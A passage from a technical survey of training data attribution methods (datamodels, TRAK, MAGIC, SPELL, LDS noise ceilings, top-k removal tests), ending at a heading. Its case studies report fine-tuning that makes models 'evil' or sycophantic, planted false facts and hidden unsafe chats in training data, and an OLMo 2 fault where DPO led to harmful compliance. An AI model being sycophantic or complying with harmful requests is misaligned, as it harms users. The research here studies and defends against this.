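On new random subsets, the predictions of these regressions had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the expected output, which is the average over training noise. The effects of single examples therefore very nearly added up in these networks, as step 3 of every LDS test assumes.

The method needs so many models that Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000, which took about a week on eight GPUs because each model took only 17 seconds. At two GPU-hours per run, as in the small LoRA runs of the earlier budget, 300,000 runs would take 600,000 GPU-hours. An LDS test needs far fewer runs because it estimates a single correlation instead of 50,000 regression weights.

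TRAK, the attribution method that Park and colleagues introduced with the LDS, is designed to get similar scores from a handful of models. It treats the network as linear in its parameters near their final values, which turns training into a logistic regression with the network's gradients as input features. A random projection compresses these gradients, and a standard formula for logistic regression then gives the effect of leaving out each example. On CIFAR-10 and on a language task with BERT, TRAK predicted the outputs of retrained models about as well as datamodels did and was 100 to 1,000 times faster.

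### The noise ceiling

Noise limits the LDS much as it limits how well a target function can correlate with the trait score. Write the measured output for subset $j$ as $y_j=s_j+e_j$. Here $s_j$ is the average output over many training runs on that subset, and $e_j$ is the noise of one run and its sampled answers. Perfect scores would predict $s_j$. If $s$ and $e$ are uncorrelated, with variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the best possible correlation is

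$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,y)}{\operatorname{SD}(s)\operatorname{SD}(y)}=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s\sqrt{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}}.$$

The ceiling is therefore the square root of the subset variance divided by the total variance. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points for the subsets' true trait rates and 4 points for the noise, which could come from 3 points of run-to-run variation plus the sampling error of about 360 answers. The ceiling is then $\sqrt{4/20}=0.45$. Averaging eight runs per subset divides the noise variance by eight and raises the ceiling to $\sqrt{4/6}=0.82$. With normally distributed values, the ceilings for a rank correlation are slightly lower, at 0.43 and 0.80.

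Averaging repeated runs on each subset raises the measured LDS, but when the total number of runs is fixed, it is better to use each run on a new subset. With 120 runs on 120 different subsets, the standard error is about 0.09, so a correlation of 0.45 is nearly five standard errors from zero. With eight runs on each of 15 subsets, the standard error is 0.27, so a correlation of 0.82 is only three standard errors from zero.

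Training once on most subsets and estimating the ceiling separately makes more sense. If the experimenter trains a second model on some of the subsets with a new seed, the two sets of outputs should have a correlation of $\sigma_s^2/(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2)$, which is 0.20 in this example. The ceiling is the square root of this correlation, or about 0.45. An LDS of 0.30 then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67 with the noise-free outputs.

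### Differentiating through the training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removes the noise instead of averaging it out. It fixes the initial parameters, the data order and every other random choice, so retrained models differ only in their data. A perfect method could then reach an LDS of 1.

MAGIC computes the influence function of such a run exactly. It gives every training example a weight $w_i$, equal to 1 in the original run, and treats the final output as a function of these weights. For plain gradient descent, step $t$ on batch $B_t$ is

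$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\sum_{i\in B_t}w_i\nabla L(z_i,\theta_t).$$

The influence of $z_i$ is the derivative of the output with respect to $w_i$. To find it, MAGIC works backwards from the end of training. Let $u_t$ be the derivative of the output with respect to the parameters at step $t$, so that $u_T=\nabla f(\theta_T)$. At each earlier step, the algorithm makes two updates:

$$\tau_i\leftarrow\tau_i-\eta_t\nabla L(z_i,\theta_t)^\top u_{t+1}\quad\text{for }i\in B_t,\qquad u_t=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,u_{t+1},$$

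where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch loss. The first update adds the example's direct effect at that step. The second accounts for how later training amplifies or erases a change in the parameters. Schioppa and colleagues' recursion follows the same effects forwards, which takes a separate calculation for every training example. One backward pass scores all of them, though only for one output.

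#### Memory and compute

The backward pass needs the model's state at every step in reverse order, and saving them all would take too much space. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2025) solves this with an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves a few states and recreates the others by repeating stretches of training. REPLAY divides the run into $k$ segments, divides each of those again, and so on. For a run of $T$ steps, it stores about $k\log_k T$ states and goes through training $1+\log_k T$ times. With 512 steps and $k=8$, that is about 24 stored states and four passes.

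Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that computing the scores for each output takes, in practice, three to five times as much compute as training the model. This is a serious drawback when explaining thousands of separate predictions. It matters much less for a trait, because the target function averages over all the target answers before differentiation and so counts as one output. If training takes two GPU-hours, the scores for one trait would take 6 to 10 GPU-hours.

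Engstrom and colleagues found that differentiating through standard training often gave infinite or useless gradients, because tiny changes in the setup altered the result erratically. They recommend modifying training so that the outcome varies smoothly with the setup. When fine-tuning Gemma-2B, for example, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant inside a square root in the optimiser's update rule. If the original run lacked such a modification, the scores apply to a slightly different run.

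#### What the near-perfect scores mean

With a random 1% of the data removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on a CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.97 on Gemma-2B, which Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned on instructions with LoRA. Existing methods reached about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma. These results weaken the claim that influence functions can't predict retraining in deep networks. At least for small random removals and smooth training, a first-order prediction works very well, and other methods do poorly mostly because of their approximations. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the removals grew towards 20% of the data, where the effect of removing data is no longer close to linear.

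Because the seed is fixed, these numbers describe one particular run, which limits what we can conclude from them about a trait. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging the predictions over several seeds turns them into predictions about new runs. In the example above, eight seeds would take 48 to 80 GPU-hours per trait. The fixed seed probably also widens the gap to methods such as TRAK, since effects peculiar to one data order lower the scores of any method that estimates an average.

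SOURCE is a compromise between MAGIC and the ordinary influence function. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) argues that following the training run can capture things the influence function misses, such as the learning rate schedule and when an example appeared in training. SOURCE divides training into a few segments and needs only a few checkpoints, but it assumes that curvature and gradients are stationary and independent within each segment. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) states this assumption explicitly.

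### Scores for language models

The table shows LDS values from three studies of fine-tuned language models. Quirke and colleagues used Bergson, their open-source attribution library, for their 400 GPT-2 runs on WikiText. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter model on short stories and predicted the loss on 500 single tokens, using 300 models, each trained without 1% of the data. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) retrained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 100 subsets of each of four instruction data sets.

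| Model and data | Method | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText | MAGIC | 0.983 |
| | SOURCE | 0.387 |
| | EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| | TrackStar | 0.184 |
| GPT-2-style model, TinyStories | MAGIC, 500 backward passes | 0.995 |
| | SPELL, 100 backward passes | 0.545 |
| | SPELL, 50 backward passes | 0.393 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruction data | AirRep | 0.262 |
| | LoGra | 0.185 |

Comparing LDS between the studies is not very informative because their noise, outputs and subsets differ. The effect of removing more data also depends on the setting. When Chen and colleagues removed 5% of the data instead of 1%, MAGIC's LDS fell from 0.91 to 0.78 on CIFAR-10 but stayed above 0.99 on the stories.

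SPELL, a method proposed by Chen and colleagues, reduces the number of backward passes. Differentiation is linear, so a single pass can score the training data for any weighted combination of outputs. SPELL measures 50 or 100 well-chosen combinations and uses them to reconstruct the scores for all 500 outputs. The LDS drops sharply but remains higher than for the other methods they tried with the same number of passes. A trait's target function, the average over a few hundred answers, is already one such combination, so MAGIC can score it exactly in one pass. SPELL would be useful for finding which training examples affect each answer.

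With 50 passes on the stories, the companion method MAGE reconstructed the whole table of scores more accurately than SPELL did (a relative error of 0.70 compared with 0.82), but had a lower LDS (0.30 compared with 0.39). Outputs with large influences dominate the reconstruction error, while the LDS gives every output the same weight. An average LDS over seven traits would likewise give a trait that the data hardly affect as much weight as one that they affect strongly.

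AirRep, from Sun and colleagues, scores examples without gradients. It is a small text-embedding model that they trained on the results of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 subsets of other data. It replaces the plain sum in step 3 with a weighted one, because they doubt that the effects of examples add up. On average it did better than LoGra, an influence function that uses compressed gradients.

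### Using a trait as the output

No published LDS appears to have a language model trait as its output. In all the studies in the table, the output is the loss on given texts or tokens. The closest case is SafeRLHF, one of Sun and colleagues' four data sets. Its answers are labelled safe or unsafe, but the output is still the loss on each test answer. On SafeRLHF, AirRep reached 0.46 and LoGra, which uses gradients, reached 0.27. A general text-embedding model, which compares texts by similarity and uses no information about training, also reached 0.27, although it scored close to zero on the other three data sets.

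For a trait, the experimenter can compute two scores from the same retrained models, one using the target function $f$ as the output and one using the trait score. The Bergson library includes a target function that should narrow the difference between them. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge rates them, and the library weights the gradient of each answer's log-probability by how far its rating is above or below the prompt's average. The result approximates the gradient of the expected rating. Quirke and colleagues cite a test of such scores on emergent misalignment, but that test involved filtering the training data and did not use the LDS.

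#### Why single examples make poor units

The main obstacle is that random subsets of single examples hardly differ from one another. If the influence scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the predicted values of $f$ over random subsets have a standard deviation of about

$$s\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{N}}.$$

If $N=25{,}000$ and the influence scores are normally distributed with the top 10% averaging 2, as in the earlier removal example, then $s=1.14$. Across random halves of the data, $f$ has a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats per token. If the trait score changes by 4 points for every 0.1 nats, its standard deviation from this source is 0.14 points. With noise of 4 points, the ceiling on the correlation is 0.036, and detecting a correlation even for perfect influence scores would take about 6,000 retrained models. Removing 1% of the data instead of half cuts the variation by another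 factor of five, so fixing the seed helps a lot in the published tests that remove 1%.

Larger units solve much of this problem. Suppose the data come from 24 sources of equal size, the average influence scores of the sources have a standard deviation of 0.5, and each subset includes 12 whole sources. Then $f$ varies by about 0.05 nats and the trait score by about 2 points. The ceiling rises to 0.45, and about 40 models are enough to detect perfect scores. Random groups would not bring this gain, because the examples in a group have to push the trait in the same direction. It therefore makes sense to group examples by source, topic or style. With groups based on source, the test shows whether the scores rank sources correctly, but not whether they rank examples correctly within a source.

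#### Crediting contributors to image generators

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, computed an LDS of this kind for image generators. They measured properties of a whole model: how clearly its images fall into distinct classes, how demographically diverse its faces are, and how high its better paintings score for beauty. The contributors were 20 labellers (each represented by one image class), 50 celebrities and 258 artists. They retrained on 100 random halves of the contributors and repeated this with three sets of subsets.

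| Method | Class separation | Diversity | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Leaving out one contributor | 0.31 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| TRAK, summed per contributor | 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mean beauty score of the contributor's own images | – | – | 0.25 |

A Shapley value is a contributor's average effect when added to different combinations of the others. Lin and colleagues estimated these values by shrinking the model, fine-tuning it briefly on many combinations and measuring the property each time. This was 5 to 19 times faster than full retraining.

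The comparison is uneven. The Shapley values come from direct measurements of the property on models with altered data, so they resemble a small datamodel. Lin and colleagues computed TRAK scores from the training loss on individual generated images, then averaged the scores. This loss is not guaranteed to track beauty or diversity, so TRAK's poor results are partly due to a bad target function.

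With only a few dozen groups, an experimenter can also use the winning approach and regress the trait score on which groups were present. For 24 sources, the regression has 24 effects to estimate, which is feasible with 120 retrained models. Its predictions can then be compared with those of the influence scores on subsets left out of the fit. If the regression predicts the trait well and the influence scores don't, the sources have additive effects that the scores don't capture.

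### Why a high LDS doesn't guarantee a successful removal

Random subsets have almost the same mixture of data as the full set. If 1,250 of 25,000 examples (5%) show a trait, their share lies between 4.7% and 5.3% in 95% of random halves. Top-k removal is meant to bring that share close to zero, far below its value in any random subset. In the normal example above, deleting the top 10% should change $f$ by more than 90 times the standard deviation for random removals of the same size. Using the LDS as evidence that the estimates predict the effect of such a removal therefore means extrapolating far beyond the subsets used to compute it.

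The LDS is also insensitive to errors at the very top of the ranking. Chen and colleagues show that if the output responds linearly to the data, the LDS is roughly the correlation between the estimated and true scores over all training examples. A method might estimate every score exactly, except that it gives 250 examples with no influence a score of three standard deviations. Plain gradient products could make this mistake with long or unusual texts. The method's LDS would still be about 0.96, but most of its 250 top-ranked examples would have no influence, and deleting them would have only about a sixth of the effect of deleting the true top 250.

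Success on one retraining test doesn't imply success on another. *dattri* (Deng, Li et al., 2024) compared several families of attribution methods on neural networks. TRAK did much better than random scores on the LDS, but only about as well as them at predicting the effect of leaving out single examples. Those effects are small and hard to distinguish from noise, which may partly explain the difference.

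Lin and colleagues ran both an LDS test and a targeted removal. For the paintings, their Shapley values had an LDS of 0.61, yet removing the top 40% of artists lowered the beauty score by only 1.86%. The LDS for class separation was also 0.61, and removing the top 40% of contributors lowered class separation by 23%. The two percentages refer to different measures and aren't strictly comparable, but a rank correlation can't be used to predict how large either effect will be.

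Using datamodels fitted to random subsets, Ilyas and colleagues found that they could make a model misclassify about half the CIFAR-10 test images by removing, for each one, fewer than 200 of the 50,000 training images. Scores learned from random subsets can therefore identify a decisive set of examples when an output depends on only a few, as the label of a single image often does.

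## Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining

Top-k removal tests the prediction that people most often want from attribution: a model trained without the highest-scoring examples would show less of the trait. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score every training example for the trait and sort the examples by score.
2. Delete a fixed share from the top of the list.
3. Retrain from the same starting checkpoint with the same settings, using several seeds.
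4. Measure the trait score and the target function $f$ on the retrained models.

A trait can weaken after a removal even if the scores are worthless, so the result means little without baselines.

### What each baseline rules out

Removing random examples and retraining controls for the smaller data set and the shorter training run. Matching the number of examples may not be enough, because the top-ranked ones can be unusually long. If they average 600 tokens and the whole data set averages 300, deleting the top 10% of examples deletes 20% of the tokens, while deleting a random 10% deletes about 10%. The experimenter can correct for this by sorting the examples into length bands and randomly removing as many from each band as the targeted removal does.

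Comparing the top-ranked examples with random examples on the same topic tests whether the influence scores identify more than the topic. Suppose most of the top-ranked examples for refusal are medical questions. Deleting them may lower the refusal rate only because the model is then trained on fewer medical questions. If deleting an equal number of random medical questions lowers it just as much, the scores identify a topic that matters but rank examples within it no better than chance.

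Deleting the lowest-ranked examples should strengthen the trait. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the predicted difference between removing the top examples and removing the bottom ones is twice the difference between removing the top examples and removing random ones, so detecting it takes about a quarter as many runs. The random baseline is still necessary because gradient dot products give extreme scores of either sign to examples with large gradients, so both ends of the ranking may contain unusual texts whose removal changes the model in the same way.

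Removing the highest-ranked examples can also have a larger effect than removing the lowest-ranked ones. In a GPT-2 experiment in *LoRIF*, deleting the 128 training blocks ranked most helpful, out of 232,585, raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) by about 0.9 with either of two gradient-based ranking methods. Deleting the 128 lowest-ranked blocks reduced it by less than 0.1.

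When the experimenter knows which examples taught the trait, deleting all of them shows whether removal can work at all. If the trait survives, a ranking's failure to remove it isn't evidence against the ranking. A ranking could still do better than this baseline, because some of the known examples may have little effect and other examples may contribute to the trait.

An unrelated capability score, such as accuracy on maths problems, helps show whether a model's trait score fell only because training went badly. This check also needs the random baseline, because removing any examples or changing any labels may lower the capability score a little.

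### How much to remove

The predicted effect of a removal depends on how the scores are distributed. The table continues the earlier case of 25,000 examples with normally distributed scores, where the trait score falls by 4 points for every decrease of 0.1 nats per token in $f$.

| Share removed | Examples removed | Predicted fall in $f$ | Predicted fall in trait score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
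| 1% | 250 | 0.030 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 1,250 | 0.118 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 2,500 | 0.200 | 8.0 |
| 25% | 6,250 | 0.362 | 14.5 |

A test that can detect a 5-point effect would miss the effect of removing the top 1% of examples, even if the scores were perfect. Removing 25% instead of 10% deletes two and a half times as many examples for less than twice the effect, and it makes the first-order prediction less reliable. If a few examples have far higher scores than expected under a normal distribution, as in the GPT-2 experiment, a much smaller removal can be enough to produce a detectable effect.

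Removing several different shares of the top-ranked examples, and retraining after each removal, is more informative than testing one share. If the trait weakens steadily as the share grows, chance variation in a single run is an unlikely explanation. If removing 1% weakens the trait but removing more has no further effect, the ranking was probably accurate only at the top, or the first 1% already included most of the examples that produce the trait. But comparing different changes to the data requires applying each change to the same examples. Luo and colleagues used the same 1,600 of 64,000 examples whether they deleted them, doubled their weight in the loss or rewrote their responses.

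### Training only on the top-ranked examples

The converse test trains the model on only the top-ranked examples. It shows whether these examples are enough to produce the trait, whereas removal shows whether the model can acquire the trait without them. The results can differ when many examples have the same effect. If 5,000 similar examples contribute to a habit, training on the top 500 may produce it, but deleting those 500 may change nothing because 4,500 remain.

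Passing the converse test is weaker evidence about where a particular model got its trait, because many texts could teach a habit that the model in fact learned elsewhere. The baseline should be a model trained on a random subset of the same size for the same number of steps, since one epoch on 10% of the data takes only a tenth of the steps of an epoch on the full dataset.

Kowal and colleagues ran both tests on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on their four half-bad data sets, which contain extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school maths problems. An LLM judge rated how "evil" or sycophantic the answers were on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the examples with the highest influence scores lowered the trait substantially in every setting, and training on only such examples strengthened it.

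Training Qwen on only the top-ranked 10–20% of a data set could produce a more "evil" model than training on the full data. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues reported a score of roughly 1% with the full data and around 10% with the selected subset. Shorter training can't explain this, because fewer steps on bad data should leave the model closer to its harmless starting point. The composition of the data may explain much of it, because half of the full data set is harmless, and any method that separates the two halves can raise the share of bad examples from 50% to nearly 100%. Comparing the top-ranked subset with an equally large random sample of the bad examples would show whether the influence scores add anything to the labels. Kowal and colleagues observed that some bad examples produced stronger misalignment than others, so the ranking may contain information that the labels don't.

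They don't describe a baseline in which random examples are removed. They do compare removing the same amount of data from the top and bottom of the ranking, which controls for the amount of data. With effects this large, the comparison is good evidence that the scores have the right direction.

#### A direction as the target function

Their best scorer, Concept Influence, is an influence function with a different target. Let $a_\ell(x;\theta)$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ when the model reads an answer $x$ that shows the trait, and let $v$ be a direction that represents the trait. In the sign convention used so far, the score is

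$$I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a_\ell(x;\theta)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

An ordinary influence function uses the likelihood of the answer's exact words, including those that have nothing to do with the trait. In one example, a misaligned answer about revenge also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The ordinary function gave high scores to training examples about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence gave high scores to ones about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. In the retraining tests, Concept Influence did better than the ordinary influence function on all four data sets and for both traits. The two methods use EK-FAC and took almost the same time.

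Two scorers that don't use gradients often did nearly as well. One is the dot product of the direction and the activation, which is much faster to compute. The other, projection difference, first subtracts the activation for the model's own answer to the same prompt. It takes longer than the dot product because the model has to write those answers, but it took 142 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence. Projection difference was the best method for sycophancy in Qwen on the opinion and medical data.

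Both did worse on the maths data, where the plain dot product sometimes failed to find the harmful examples. A wrong sum hardly resembles an "evil" answer, so its activation provides little information about the trait, but its gradient can still show how training on it would change the model.

### Planted facts and unsafe chats

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested removal on false facts in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods. They chose 20 entities, such as Microsoft, Rome and the piano, and replaced the correct entity with a wrong one in half of each entity's training examples. A model might learn that an Italian cheese comes from Canada. The training set had 5,473 examples, including 3,000 unrelated facts and about 60 false examples per entity. They fine-tuned three models with LoRA, removed the ten top-ranked examples per entity and retrained.

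The table shows how often the retrained models gave the false answer, in per cent. BM25 is a standard keyword search. The gradient cosine divides the gradient dot product by the lengths of both gradients, and LESS also corrects for how the optimiser scales its steps.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.9 | 22.2 | 27.3 |
| Activation similarity | 13.3 | 28.3 | 20.2 |
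| Gradient dot product | 17.0 | 24.1 | 32.5 |
| Gradient cosine | 12.7 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| LESS | 12.4 | 14.8 | 23.0 |
| DataInf | 15.5 | 19.4 | – |
| EK-FAC | 15.5 | 14.8 | – |

A gradient-based method did best on each model, but the plain gradient dot product did worse than keyword search on both Llama models. The curvature in EK-FAC did not help much. On Llama 3.2 1B, EK-FAC took ten times as long as the gradient cosine and left the retrained model giving more false answers.

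Jiao and colleagues report no results for removing random examples in this experiment, which makes the size of the effect hard to judge. They evaluated only questions that the original model had answered falsely in all five attempts, so the rate of false answers before removal was about 100% by construction. Some of those answers were probably borderline, and a model retrained on the same data with another seed would get some of them right. The fall to between 1% and 33% therefore overstates the effect of removal. The comparison between methods is fairer, but for Pythia it probably depends on about 25 questions or fewer, so the gap between LESS and activation similarity is less than one question.

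#### Finding the source and changing the model

Jiao and colleagues compared two measures of success on FTRACE, an older benchmark of true facts. With Llama 3.1 8B, keyword search ranked 87% of the supporting examples in its top 50, while LESS ranked only 4% there. But when they removed each method's top ten examples and retrained, the model answered 39% of the questions correctly after the keyword search removals and 29% after the LESS removals. LESS evidently found examples that affected the answers but weren't labeled as support, so removal by source label can't serve as a strict ceiling.

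*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* offers one reason why gradient methods overlook supporting text. If a model gives the correct next token probability $p$, then

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{NLO}},$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}=-\log p$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and $L_{\text{NLO}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the negative log-odds. For a fact that the model already predicts with $p=0.99$, the factor $1-p$ shrinks the gradient to a hundredth. Using the negative log-odds for the gradients improved the retraining results of TRAK, EK-FAC and the gradient dot product on part of FTRACE, by up to 4.9 times. The same correction might help with a trait that a model has learned very thoroughly, though nobody seems to have tested this.

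#### Thirty unsafe examples

The other removal test in DATE-LM concerns a disposition. Jiao and colleagues hid between 66 and 97 unsafe examples from one of three sources among 10,000 ordinary chats. They removed the 30 examples that each method ranked highest, retrained, and measured the share of answers that a judge rated as fully unsafe. Removing the examples that LESS ranked highest lowered this share in eight of nine combinations of model and source. For Llama 3.1 8B with examples from ToxicChat, it fell from 40.7% to 22.7%. In all nine combinations, LESS also gave the lowest share when compared with activation similarity, a gradient-based detector called GradSafe, and Wildguard, a language model trained to classify unsafe text.

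That consistency is more convincing than any single number. In four of the nine cases, removing the 30 examples LESS ranked highest gave a safer model than training with no unsafe examples, which is unlikely to be a real effect. In another, removing the examples chosen by activation similarity raised the share of unsafe answers from 60% to 74%. All the rates for one source are multiples of 2%, which suggests five answers to each of only ten prompts. Several runs with 30 random examples removed would have measured the noise, though they would have shown little about the unsafe examples, because each run would have had less than a one-in-three chance of removing any.

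Wildguard identified the unsafe examples more reliably than LESS, with an average precision of 0.83 compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for LESS, depending on the model (a perfect ranking scores 1). But retraining without Wildguard's selections produced less safe models than retraining without LESS's. As with the facts, the examples that best fit the label were not necessarily the most influential.

In another experiment, Jiao and colleagues added about 100 safe refusals of similar requests to the ordinary chats. On Llama 3.2 1B, the average precision of LESS fell from 0.70 to 0.48 and that of EK-FAC from 0.61 to 0.33, while Wildguard's hardly changed. Deleting a mixture of refusals and unsafe answers could leave the trait unchanged or even strengthen it, but they didn't retrain in this setting.

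In the other, they replaced the prepared target answers with the fine-tuned model's own unsafe answers. On Pythia, the precision of LESS for one source fell from 1.000 to 0.002, below what a random ranking would give. Kowal and colleagues also used the fine-tuned model's own answers as targets, without this problem, so it is worth checking in each new setting whether such targets work.

### A fault in published preference data

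In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Goodfire's study of OLMo 2, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced an unintended fault in the 7-billion-parameter model. The SFT checkpoint refused nearly all harmful requests. After DPO, the model still refused them when they appeared alone, but it complied 7.63% of the time when the prompt also contained a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

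To find the cause, Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts that trigger the behaviour and averaged the difference between the SFT model's activations on a harmful and a harmless answer. For each of the 378,341 preference pairs, they computed the same difference between the preferred and the rejected answer, then ranked the pairs by how closely this difference aligned with the average. They compared this ranking with those from LESS and an LLM judge that rated how much more toxic the preferred answer was. Then they deleted the top-ranked pairs or switched their labels, and reran DPO.

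Each model answered 120 prompts from real users, 100 times per prompt. The judge agreed well with a human annotator (Cohen's kappa 0.81). The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

| Ranking | Delete 3,000 | Delete 12,000 | Delete 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
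| Activation similarity | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| LLM judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Deleting the 30,000 pairs that activation similarity ranked highest, about 8% of the data, cut the harmful rate by 63% from its original level. Switching their labels cut it by 78%. Switching the labels on 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate, to 4.96%, perhaps because so many wrong labels weaken DPO as a whole. Compared with random changes of the same kind and size, deletion lowered the rate by 57% and switching by 67%.

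The published intervals come from resampling the prompts, so they leave out the noise between training runs. The rates for the original model and the three models retrained after random deletions have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, which is a rough estimate of that noise. A fall from about 7% to 3% is far larger, so the removals clearly worked. The differences between the better methods are mostly too small to rank them.

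LESS is an exception. Deleting its top 12,000 pairs lowered the rate to 3.10%, but deleting 30,000 left it at 5.78%. Xiao and Aranguri suspect that gradients measure the loss's local sensitivity to single examples, which becomes noisy for examples unlike the target. Another possibility is that the additional 18,000 pairs included many that taught the model to refuse. An experimenter who tested only the smallest removal would have preferred LESS to activation similarity, while one who tested only the largest would have rated LESS much lower.

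Activation similarity also took the least compute. Ranking all the pairs took 12 hours on an H100 GPU and cost about $30, compared with 128 hours and $320 for LESS. The LLM judge cost $500.

Deletion did little harm to the capability scores. Accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems was 72.9% after 30,000 pairs chosen by activation similarity were deleted, compared with 72.5% originally. Switching 30,000 labels lowered it to 68.2%, but random switching lowered it nearly as much, to 68.5%. The loss therefore comes from switching so many labels and depends little on which pairs were switched.

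Xiao and Aranguri also removed whole sources. Twenty language models had written the answers in the preference data, and some had written unusually many of the preferred answers in the top 3,000 pairs. Deleting every pair with an answer from the four most over-represented models lowered the harmful rate to as low as 1.17%, an 85% reduction. This removed much more data, since those four models had written about a quarter of the preferred answers alone. Xiao and Aranguri didn't test a random removal of equal size, so the result can't be compared directly with the others. It does suggest that scores too noisy to rank single examples may still identify a bad source.

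### From contaminated sources to broad traits

In all these cases, the model learned a behavior from a limited set of examples that had something in common, such as a false answer or compliance with a harmful request, while the rest of its data did little to teach that behavior. These factors mattered more than the share of bad examples, which was half of the data in the misalignment experiments but less than 1% in the tests with unsafe chats.

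Many training examples may teach the same habit, such as arguing both sides, and this repetition can make them harder to rank correctly. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports experiments that train Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts and vary the number of differently worded documents stating each fact. When this number rose from 1 to 50 in one task, TRAK's recall of the correct documents fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Keyword search continued to do well because each fact contained a unique name, which a broad trait doesn't have. These results measure ranking, without retraining. In a removal test, any documents the ranking missed could also still teach the fact.

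Kowal and colleagues ran the closest successful test on ordinary data. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations of which 2–3% are toxic. Training on all the English data raised the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100 and the instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% that the activation dot product ranked as safest gave an "evil" score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score. The dot product did better than both influence functions in this test.

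This result is useful for choosing data, but it is weak evidence about attribution. The model trained on 5% of the data took far fewer steps, so it would have stayed closer to the base model's 0.5 whichever examples were used, and Kowal and colleagues do not describe a comparison with a model trained on a random 5%. The effect is also less than two points on a 100-point scale.

Xiao and Aranguri also found broader changes in OLMo 2's behavior after DPO. It used bold type about six times as often as before and gave longer replies to short greetings. They found preference pairs whose activation differences matched these changes, but they tested removal only for harmful compliance, because each test required a full DPO run. Rosser and Lee removed top-ranked examples for similar behaviors in Olmo 3, including the use of bold type.

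## Broad traits that survive the removal of their top-ranked examples

For most of the traits that Rosser and Lee studied in Olmo 3, deleting the top-ranked examples weakened the trait no more than deleting random ones. The result, from a short research project published in July 2026, surprised them because they had expected deleting the most important 5% or 10% of the examples to be enough.

### Seven traits in Olmo 3

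Rosser and Lee picked traits on which fine-tuned Olmo 3 differed from the mid-trained model. They excluded SFT examples longer than 8,192 tokens and trained the adapter on a 1% sample of the rest. The run was short, but it taught the model the answer format. The mid-trained model separated its reasoning cleanly from its final answer in 35.2% of responses, compared with 97.6% after this run and 99.6% for the published model.

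EK-FAC, activation similarity, a linear probe and an LLM judge each ranked all 25,000 examples for every trait. The adapter was then retrained from the mid-trained checkpoint without the top 10% of each ranking, and in a second round without the top 25%. For comparison, it was also retrained with equal numbers of random examples removed.

Deleting the top-ranked examples clearly reduced only refusal. For the other six traits, no ranking was reliably better than random deletion, and targeted deletion often left more of the trait than random deletion did. The one striking reduction, from the probe for ethical frameworks, came from the run in which fine-tuning had largely failed. For the habit of arguing both sides, Rosser and Lee also deleted increasing shares of the data in the order of the judge's ranking, but this weakened the trait no more than deleting random examples did.

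With about 100 answers per model and trait, a single comparison can't detect small effects, and a 5-point effect of one method on one trait could easily have gone unnoticed. The average across comparisons is more sensitive. Six traits, four methods and two removal levels make 48 comparisons with random removal. Even if these share one random-removal model per level, the average has a standard error from sampling of only about 1.6 points. An average advantage of 5 points over random removal would probably have been visible, although noise between training runs makes this less certain.

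The most puzzling case is the habit of telling users that their feelings are valid. About 50 of the 25,000 training documents (0.2%) combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", and 300 (1.2%) contain the word "feeling". Removing 2,500 documents could have included all of these, yet the model didn't use the phrase less often after removals based on any of the rankings. Either the rankings missed many of these documents, or the model can learn the habit without them.

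The first explanation is plausible for the judge, which was told to ignore the topic, so documents that only contain the phrase may not have ranked near the top. Finding the 300 documents by keyword search, deleting them and retraining would help distinguish the two explanations without any attribution method.

### The positive control

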